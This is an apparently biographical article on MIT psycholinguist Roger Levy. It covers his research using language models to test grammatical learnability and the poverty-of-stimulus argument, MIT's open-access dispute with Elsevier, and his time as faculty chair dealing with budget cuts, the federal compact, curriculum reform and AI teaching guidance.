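Hu, Gauthier, Qian, Wilcox and Levy extended the tests in 2020 to 34 sets of English sentences, covering agreement, garden paths, filler-gap links and other patterns. They compared 20 combinations of model type and amount of training text. The models they trained themselves used from about 1 million to 40 million words, and over that range the type of model affected the grammar scores much more than the amount of text did. Plain recurrent networks did worse than models that build a tree for the sentence as they predict its words. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text (2 raised to the average surprisal), predicted the grammar scores poorly. The models are now old and tiny, and the finding about data applies only to small corpora, but the finding about perplexity has lasted.

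Later work with Levy suggests why. James Michaelov, Levy and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that three simple factors could explain up to 98% of the variation in models' word-by-word behavior: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and how closely its meaning fits the context. Sentences that depend on an abstract rule are rare in ordinary text, so a model can get them wrong and lose little overall accuracy.

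Most of these tests used English. In 2025 Daria Kryvosheieva and Levy wrote similar tests for Basque, Hindi and Swahili. They found that multilingual models handled some patterns easily but had trouble with others, such as Basque agreement in sentences with indirect objects.

### What a learner could get from the input

Filler-gap links matter to linguists because of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children come to know things about their language that they could not have learned from what they hear, so they must have been born with some of that knowledge. Linguists often cite islands as an example, because nobody tells children which questions are impossible.

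Wilcox, Futrell and Levy addressed this argument in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, published in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2023. Their models ranged from a recurrent network trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia to GPT-3. The models learned that fillers and gaps are linked, that the link can span long distances, and that the filler must be in the right structural position above the gap. For most of the islands tested, the filler also had less effect inside the island than outside it. The authors concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for this part of English.

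The small network is the important one because its 90 million words of training text are roughly what a child hears in six years. Levy estimates that a child in a middle-class American family hears about 15 million words a year, within a factor of two. He told Potts in 2022 that the results far exceeded his expectations. After years of working with corpora, he had thought a model might predict text well just by memorizing long strings of words and pasting them together.

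In the same interview he said of the innateness arguments, "I just think that those arguments were wrong." In his view, linguists made the mistake of deciding in advance what the evidence for a rule would look like. A linguist states a rule in certain terms and finds no sentences in a corpus that show it. But a learner may describe the same pattern in other terms, for which there is plenty of evidence. If so, linguists need another explanation for why many languages share certain structures.

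Levy gave a similar explanation for the most famous example in the debate. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model would rule out "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse on identical grounds, because neither had ever occurred. In 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that the grammatical version was about 200,000 times more probable under a simple model based on classes of words. Levy conjectures that Chomsky was thinking in raw probabilities, which are practically zero for both sentences, although their log probabilities differ by almost 18 bits.

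Levy cautioned that the models show learnability, meaning what a learner could in principle acquire from a given kind and amount of input, rather than how children learn. He described the result as a lower bound on an upper bound. A child might learn more than a network, which gets only text, because the child also sees and hears the world the words are about, or might learn less, because networks extract more from each word than people do.

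The most direct criticism came from Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir in 2024. They tested more complicated filler-gap sentences, including "the report that Kim filed without reading", in which one filler goes with two gaps. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not learn these patterns adequately. One network improved considerably when they added extra examples to the training text, which suggests that natural text contains too few. This seriously limits Levy's 2022 statement, because the evidence against innateness is good for the basic link and for several islands but doesn't extend to every case linguists have raised. A network that learns a rule proves that the input was sufficient for some learner, but these failures don't prove that the input was insufficient, because the networks may be the wrong learners.

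A learner's success also does not show that it has no built-in preferences. Levy said in 2022 that networks have their own biases, which nobody understood well, and that some of the best studies show networks learning patterns that are very rare in human languages. This suggests to him that their biases are not closely tailored to human language. Others go further, arguing that a system that learns "impossible" languages as easily as real ones can teach us nothing about people. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that the premise is doubtful. In a 2024 study they wrote with Julie Kallini and others, every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than English. People may also be less restricted than the argument assumes. In a 2003 experiment, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as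 real Italian.

Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt responded to Futrell and Mahowald's article with a commentary titled *LLMs are not children*. According to the summary in the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), they argue that models fall short of formal linguistic theory in explaining what human languages are like and the path children take in acquiring them. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models may take a different path from children, but answer that a system that succeeds at learning language still shows how such learning is possible and widens the range of innate biases worth looking for. These biases could be soft preferences, some of them useful outside language, rather than the strict and purely linguistic limits that generative linguists have usually assumed.

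Lidz and Howitt's point is compatible with what Levy said in 2022, since he never offered the models as an account of children's development. But it does show how much the learnability results leave out. That six years of text is enough for a network does not explain why a three-year-old makes particular mistakes.

### Asking a model is a different test

Once chatbots became common, many researchers stopped measuring probabilities and instead asked a model whether a sentence was grammatical. Hu and Levy showed in 2023 that the two methods can give different answers. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, they tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on predicting words, judging which word made better sense, and judging grammar.

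For the keys and the cabinet, the direct method measures the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is". The alternative is to ask the model which of the two words is likelier to come next, or which of two sentences is better English. Answering takes more than the ability to continue a sentence correctly, because the model also has to process a question about language and produce a judgment. Similarly, many fluent speakers would struggle to explain a rule they follow every day.

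The models' answers to questions were generally less accurate than direct measurements of their probabilities, and the two agreed less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar cannot prove that a model has failed to learn the grammar. They also warned that researchers lose valuable information when companies do not reveal their models' probabilities.

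Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether 80 English sentences were correct, and reported that the models tended to answer yes and could not tell good sentences from bad. In 2024 Hu, Kyle Mahowald, Gary Lupyan, Anna Ivanova and Levy publicly disputed this conclusion after re-examining the same material by comparing probabilities. With this method, the models scored well and also reflected finer differences in people's judgments of the sentences.

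Newer models are far better at answering questions about grammar. One set of critics had asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" would be grammatical if "glart" were both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning to please. When Futrell and Mahowald put the question to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it gave the answer the critics wanted and added a sensible caveat about which noun would be the subject. Futrell and Mahowald admit they were unsure how to answer it themselves. They still think answering such questions is a different test from producing ordinary text, because a model may use separate systems for the two.

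### What probability reveals about grammar

Direct measurement also has a problem, because a sentence's probability does not depend only on whether it is grammatical. Under GPT-2, the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, while the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical one is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Comparing matched sentences avoids this problem in practice, but for years researchers relied on this method without a full account of why it should work.

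Hu, Wilcox, Siyuan Song, Mahowald and Levy provided one in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026). They start from simple assumptions about how the text in a corpus comes about. People have something to say, and they usually say it grammatically but occasionally make a mistake. In simplified form:

P(string) ≈ P(message) × P(wording | message)

Suppose that a common message has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a rare one 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that each can be worded in just one correct and one incorrect way, and that speakers choose the correct wording 99% of the time. (Real messages have many wordings, but the reasoning is the same.)

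| | Correct wording | Incorrect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |
| Rare message | 0.000000099 | 0.000000001 |

In each row, the correct wording is 99 times more probable than the incorrect one, a difference of 6.6 bits. The probability of the message affects both wordings equally, so it cancels out. Across rows, however, the incorrect wording of the common message is about 100 times more probable than the correct wording of the rare one, so no single probability cutoff could separate correct wordings from incorrect ones.

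The authors derived three predictions from this reasoning, and tests on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese supported all three. The two sentences in a pair should have similar probabilities, because they express nearly the same message. The difference in probability should be larger where people see a larger difference in acceptability. And when all the sentences are pooled, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones should overlap heavily.

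A perfect model of a corpus would show the same overlap, because it would reflect how often people say things. Critics therefore can't use the overlap as evidence that a model has no grasp of grammar. The analysis also implies that the matched-sentence method works to the extent that the two sentences share a message, so a pair that differs in meaning as well as grammar is weak evidence.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Levy co-wrote, tested whether models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that their probabilities don't reflect. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The probe did better than probability on tests based on human judgments of grammar. It did worse on pairs where both sentences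 were grammatical but one was less plausible, as a detector of grammar should. A probe trained only on English also beat probability in many other languages, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability.

So the models contain information about grammaticality that is partly separate from how likely a sentence is. This is evidence against the idea that they have learned only which strings are common. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information when producing text.

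### Models and minds

Levy does not think the human mind works like a transformer, the type of network behind GPT and most current language models. In 2022 he gave two reasons, one about structure and one about memory.

Levy's leading hypothesis was that people combine meanings in largely tree-shaped ways, and that these trees play a causal role in understanding. He illustrated this with ambiguous sentences. A psycholinguist can ask whether a reader holds one interpretation or several, and can attach a probability to each. A neural network has no separate interpretations to count, because it turns the whole context into one set of numbers. As a theory of the mind, it would imply either that people entertain every interpretation at once or that they never represent some of them at all. Levy finds the first implausible, since it is hard even to bring every meaning of a sentence to mind.

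He added that transformers also build tree-like structure, but only implicitly. Tiwalayo Eisape, Vineet Gangireddy, Levy and Yoon Kim found support for this later in 2022. They trained probes to recover a partial parse from a model's internal activity partway through a sentence. When they altered that activity to favor a different parse, the model's predictions changed to match. Levy thinks the useful comparison is between models that build trees explicitly and models that do not. If the models with trees match human behavior better, people probably use trees too. The 2020 grammar tests gave some early support, as did a 2021 study in which Qian, Levy and colleagues improved small transformers by training them to predict parses along with words. Both results concern learning from limited text, and neither shows directly what happens in a person's head.

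Levy's other doubt concerned memory. GPT-2 has access to the exact text of up to 1,024 earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and as far as anyone knows, people have no such store. GPT-style models also cannot revise their representation of an earlier word in light of a later one, whereas people do revise their understanding of what they have already heard. Levy thought recurrent networks were intuitively a better match. He still considered the transformer's mechanisms worth testing as hypotheses about people, especially where purely symbolic theories have made little progress.

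Levy also uses the models more modestly, as a quick source of estimates of what people expect. Here too he looks for differences, in this case between people's guesses and the text they encounter. People asked to continue "In the spring and" tend to name another season, but in a large collection of books the next word is more often "early" than "fall" or "winter". Levy thinks associations between words pull people's guesses away from what they have read and heard.

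In *Are language models models?*, another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Philip Resnik argues that language models are good tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. In his view, a cognitive model should have parts that correspond to parts of the mind. Neural networks are physically unlike brains, and Resnik sees little reason to expect them to follow the same mental steps. Different systems can solve the same problem in different ways, as when sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by using echoes. He adds that language involves many very different problems, which gives evolution and engineering even more room to arrive at different solutions.

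Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if a group of sharks with easily examined brains arrived. They would have to ask which parts of hunting any hunter needs and which are peculiar to dolphins. Futrell and Mahowald also think that psycholinguists have exaggerated how separate the problems of language are, and they expect similar solutions to emerge more often than Resnik does. This expectation has yet to be tested thoroughly. The shark analogy supports studying language models more than it supports treating them as models of people. Levy's remarks about memory give Resnik some support on the narrower question of mechanism, although Levy sees more promise in the models as a source of hypotheses.

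## Honors, open-access publishing and faculty leadership

While at San Diego, Levy won two major early-career awards. The National Science Foundation's CAREER award (2010–2015) supports faculty who combine research with teaching, and the Sloan fellowship (2012–2014) goes to scientists whom senior colleagues judge especially promising. He spent 2013–14 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which gives scholars a year for their own projects. In 2024 he received a Guggenheim Fellowship, which recognizes an established record of work.

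Levy's curriculum vitae also lists several conference prizes. A 2010 paper on matching images with text won the best student paper award at a leading multimedia conference. In 2016 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave a best paper award to Levy, Dario Gutiérrez and Benjamin Bergen for work on whether words that sound alike tend to have related meanings. Meilin Zhan won the Marr Prize, the Cognitive Science Society's award for student papers, in 2018 for the study of Mandarin classifiers. Two more papers won awards in 2023, one showing that preceding text can change how acceptable a language model rates a sentence and one on combining a language model with a program that does formal logic.

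MIT's School of Science gave Levy its undergraduate teaching prize in 2023 for a new class on computational psycholinguistics. MIT also gave him an award in 2017 for his work on the Day of Action, a day of campus events about political and social problems.

### The dispute with Elsevier

Open-access research is free for anyone to read online. Under the older subscription system, scholars write and review articles without payment from the publisher, which then charges the scholars' own university libraries for access. Levy objects to this arrangement and has refused to review for the journals of Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers.

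Those journals have been hard to avoid in his own career. His 2008 paper on surprisal, the 2013 study of reading times with Smith, and "keep it maximal" all appeared in Elsevier journals. He also has an editorial role at the open-access journal *Glossa Psycholinguistics*.

Levy chaired MIT's Committee on the Library System for five years, according to MIT Faculty Governance's *Faculty Officers*. He worked with the libraries on the Framework for Publisher Contracts, which MIT announced in October 2019. Under the Framework, authors keep their copyright and don't have to waive their university's open-access policy. Publishers put articles in university repositories on publication or make it easy for authors to do so. They also let researchers analyze subscribed articles by computer, preserve articles for the long term, and charge a fair price based on the cost of their services.

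Levy and Chris Bourg, the director of the MIT libraries, often presented the draft to faculty together. They told colleagues plainly that MIT might cancel its contract with Elsevier. Bourg told SPARC, an open-access advocacy group, that it helped to have professors who could talk to other professors as equals. Levy was a useful example because he published in Elsevier journals and still supported the possible cancellation. Most of the questions were about how people would get articles after a cancellation.

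In 2020 Elsevier would not agree to the Framework's principles, including the one on copyright, and MIT let its contract for about 675 journals lapse that July. MIT kept permanent access to older issues. For newer articles, readers at first relied on free copies and loans from other libraries. When some researchers, especially in the life sciences, kept objecting to the delays, MIT began buying single articles on demand.

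MIT estimates that it saves about $2 million a year, more than 80% of what it used to spend. It now spends about $300,000 a year on single articles. The libraries deliver 92% of articles within a minute and 97% within an hour. These delivery figures count only requested articles, so they miss the effect on a researcher who would once have glanced at ten papers and now requests two. SPARC also published the account partly to inspire other libraries to consider canceling.

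Elsevier reopened talks in 2022. MIT asked for a list of the goods and services it would be paying for. It also asked that every MIT author, including those who were not the main contact for a paper, have the right to post the article in a repository immediately. MIT turned down Elsevier's offer of its standard "read and publish" contract, in which a university pays both to read the journals and to publish its own articles open access.

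Publishers have a reasonable case for being paid something. Even when authors and reviewers work for free, someone has to manage peer review, edit the articles, look for fraud and keep everything online, all of which costs money. If every author could post a free copy on the day of publication, libraries would have less reason to subscribe. A read-and-publish contract preserves the publisher's income while making articles free to read. But that doesn't make a particular price fair. In its own analysis, MIT found that Elsevier's offer contained no savings from buying in bulk.

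MIT was still out of contract in 2026. In the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2026), Bourg reported that more than 200 other institutions had endorsed the Framework, and that the share of MIT faculty articles available free had risen from 38% to 50% over about a decade. Half were still behind paywalls, even at one of the universities most committed to open access. The Open Access Tracking Project's *MIT Graduate Student Council* (2026) reports that the council also passed a resolution supporting libraries that leave large journal packages. The students wanted promotion and tenure decisions to depend less on journal metrics.

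Meanwhile, the libraries have canceled more subscriptions, this time because MIT cut their budget. They also planned to close two library buildings, Dewey and Barker, in June 2026 and to reduce the staff of a third, Rotch, a year later. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that readers would lose access to the shelves and have to request individual items.

Elizabeth Cavicchi, an instructor at MIT, mourned these closures in the same issue of the newsletter. She described walking among the shelves and finding things she had not been looking for. Her brother, who graduated in 1982, recalled teaching himself engineering in Barker by taking down several books on one topic and comparing them. Bourg defends the cuts with evidence that people borrow fewer physical items and, except at one renovated library, visit less during staffed hours. Cavicchi does not mention Elsevier, and her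 complaint is separate from the dispute over journals. Quick delivery does little to address her complaint, because readers have to know what to request.

### Representing the faculty

Levy was president of the Cognitive Science Society, the main international association in his field, in 2024–25. He and his students have presented much of their work at its annual conference. The MIT faculty elected him as its next chair in May 2024, as The Tech's *May 15 open faculty meeting celebrates faculty and holds amendment votes* (2024) reported. His two-year term began in July 2025.

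The chair is the faculty's highest elected representative, with duties set out in MIT Faculty Governance's *The Chair of the Faculty* (2025). The chair leads the Faculty Policy Committee, appoints the heads of the other standing committees, and runs most of the monthly faculty meeting. The chair also meets privately with MIT's president every two weeks, meets regularly with the provost and chancellor, and attends meetings of the Corporation, MIT's board of trustees. Other duties include settling complaints about exam scheduling. A committee nominates one candidate for chair, though faculty members can nominate others before the vote.

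This gives the chair a great deal of access but limited power. In *Faculty Governance* (2025), his first column for the faculty newsletter, Levy reported that MIT expected to lose about $300 million a year, one-sixth of its general budget, because of a new federal tax on university endowments and possible changes to federal research funding. Because faculty governance has no authority over the budget, Levy could promise only to convey the faculty's concerns, press for the reasons behind decisions to be made public, and keep the process collaborative.

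The faculty had more influence over MIT's response to the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education. The Trump administration sent the compact to MIT and eight other universities on October 1, 2025, offering favorable treatment in federal funding to those that accepted conditions on matters such as admissions, tuition and campus speech. *MIT rejects the Trump administration's compact* (Ogueh, Tang and Chu, 2025) reports that President Sally Kornbluth rejected it on October 10, after student and faculty groups had called for her to do so.

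Levy wrote that within days the faculty officers had received correspondence that was "stunning in its volume, depth, and range of opinion". People differed over how MIT should respond and why, but the prevailing view was that it must refuse. Levy wrote that he had never seen academics so passionate or so nearly unanimous. The Faculty Policy Committee helped convey these views to Kornbluth and the Corporation.

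These informal channels mattered because the faculty meeting with the Compact on its agenda did not take place until October 22, twelve days after the rejection. According to MIT Faculty Governance's *Record of the October 22, 2025 Faculty Meeting* (2025), the meeting had a quorum with 58 faculty members present. That was about one in twenty of the faculty. The messages were not necessarily representative either, since they came from people who chose to write. But Levy had heard from far more than the few colleagues a chair knows well, and the administration and the Corporation agreed with the views he heard.

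He also sees the faculty's size as a problem for representation. People can recognize thousands of faces, so in principle MIT's just under 1,100 professors could all recognize one another, but a person's core social group is more like 150. The officers therefore can't represent the faculty by relying on people they already know. One remedy is a nearly forty-year-old tradition of inviting 15 to 20 randomly chosen professors to a monthly lunch or dinner with no set agenda. The officers then send senior administrators a summary without names. Random selection reaches people who would never write to the chair, although they can still decline the invitation.

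By the end of his first year, Levy was worried that the faculty were losing touch with one another. In *Relationships Strong Enough to Solve Problems* (2026), he drew on communication research to argue that people work together best in person, less well by video, and worst by phone or text. Colleagues had told him that people were around less than they had been a decade earlier. The faculty's response rate to MIT's quality-of-life survey had fallen by at least 12% since before the pandemic, and tenured respondents spent about half a day less on campus each week than untenured ones. He also cited a study of recorded conversations, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 300 each year between 2005 and 2019.

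Levy called his conclusions tentative, and the evidence is weak. Professors may ignore a survey because they are tired of surveys, and the recordings were neither about MIT nor made after the pandemic. The stories from colleagues are more relevant, but as he noted, people often say that things used to be better.

### The curriculum and AI

The largest decision of Levy's term concerns the General Institute Requirements, the subjects that every MIT undergraduate must take. A task force that his predecessor, Mary Fuller, helped set up in 2024 released draft proposals in February 2026. The proposals would reduce the requirements from 17 subjects to 15 and replace the fixed science core with more flexible options, including probability, statistics and machine learning.

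In *Committees, Task Forces, and Working Groups* (2026), Levy compared the draft to a preprint, a paper that scholars circulate for comment before final publication. The formal structure of the requirements had not changed for decades. He said this might be because change is difficult when time, staff and money are short, or because the structure still works. He asked his colleagues to consider what would serve future students best, and to remember that the decision belonged to MIT as a whole, however much it affected their own departments.

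Leaders of the materials science department objected in detail in the faculty newsletter. They argued that under the draft, students would reach advanced classes with different preparation. Some would lack the physics they need for semiconductors, for example, and the department would have to add classes to fill the gaps. Students would gain choice in their first year but lose it later, when they are better able to use it. The leaders wanted each major to teach statistics and machine learning within its existing classes, much as MIT already handles communication skills. Their point about gaps is strong, because the draft itself acknowledged that departments might need catch-up classes.

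Faculty reactions at the February meeting ranged from disappointment to enthusiasm, according to MIT Physics' *Faculty discuss new TFUAP curriculum proposal at February meeting* (2026). The task force revised its proposals, and Levy and Vice Chancellor David Darmofal sent the final report to the MIT community on May 22. In their letter, *Final report and next steps* (2026), they invited further comment before an eventual faculty vote. Levy's term runs until June 2027, when the materials scientist W. Craig Carter will succeed him.

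In January 2026, Levy, the provost and the chancellor set up a committee on the use of AI in teaching, learning and research training. The committee issued its final report in August, and Levy passed its main advice on to instructors in MIT Faculty Governance's *Teaching Guidance for the Fall 2026 Semester* (2026).

MIT does not require instructors to have an AI policy, but Levy urged them to post one because the committee had found that students want to know when AI is forbidden, allowed or required. Instructors can adapt one of four model policies. He also passed on the committee's advice to tell students if AI produced much of the teaching material or helped with grading, and he encouraged instructors to keep up with what current systems can do. Each instructor still decides, so a student may have to follow opposite rules in different classes.
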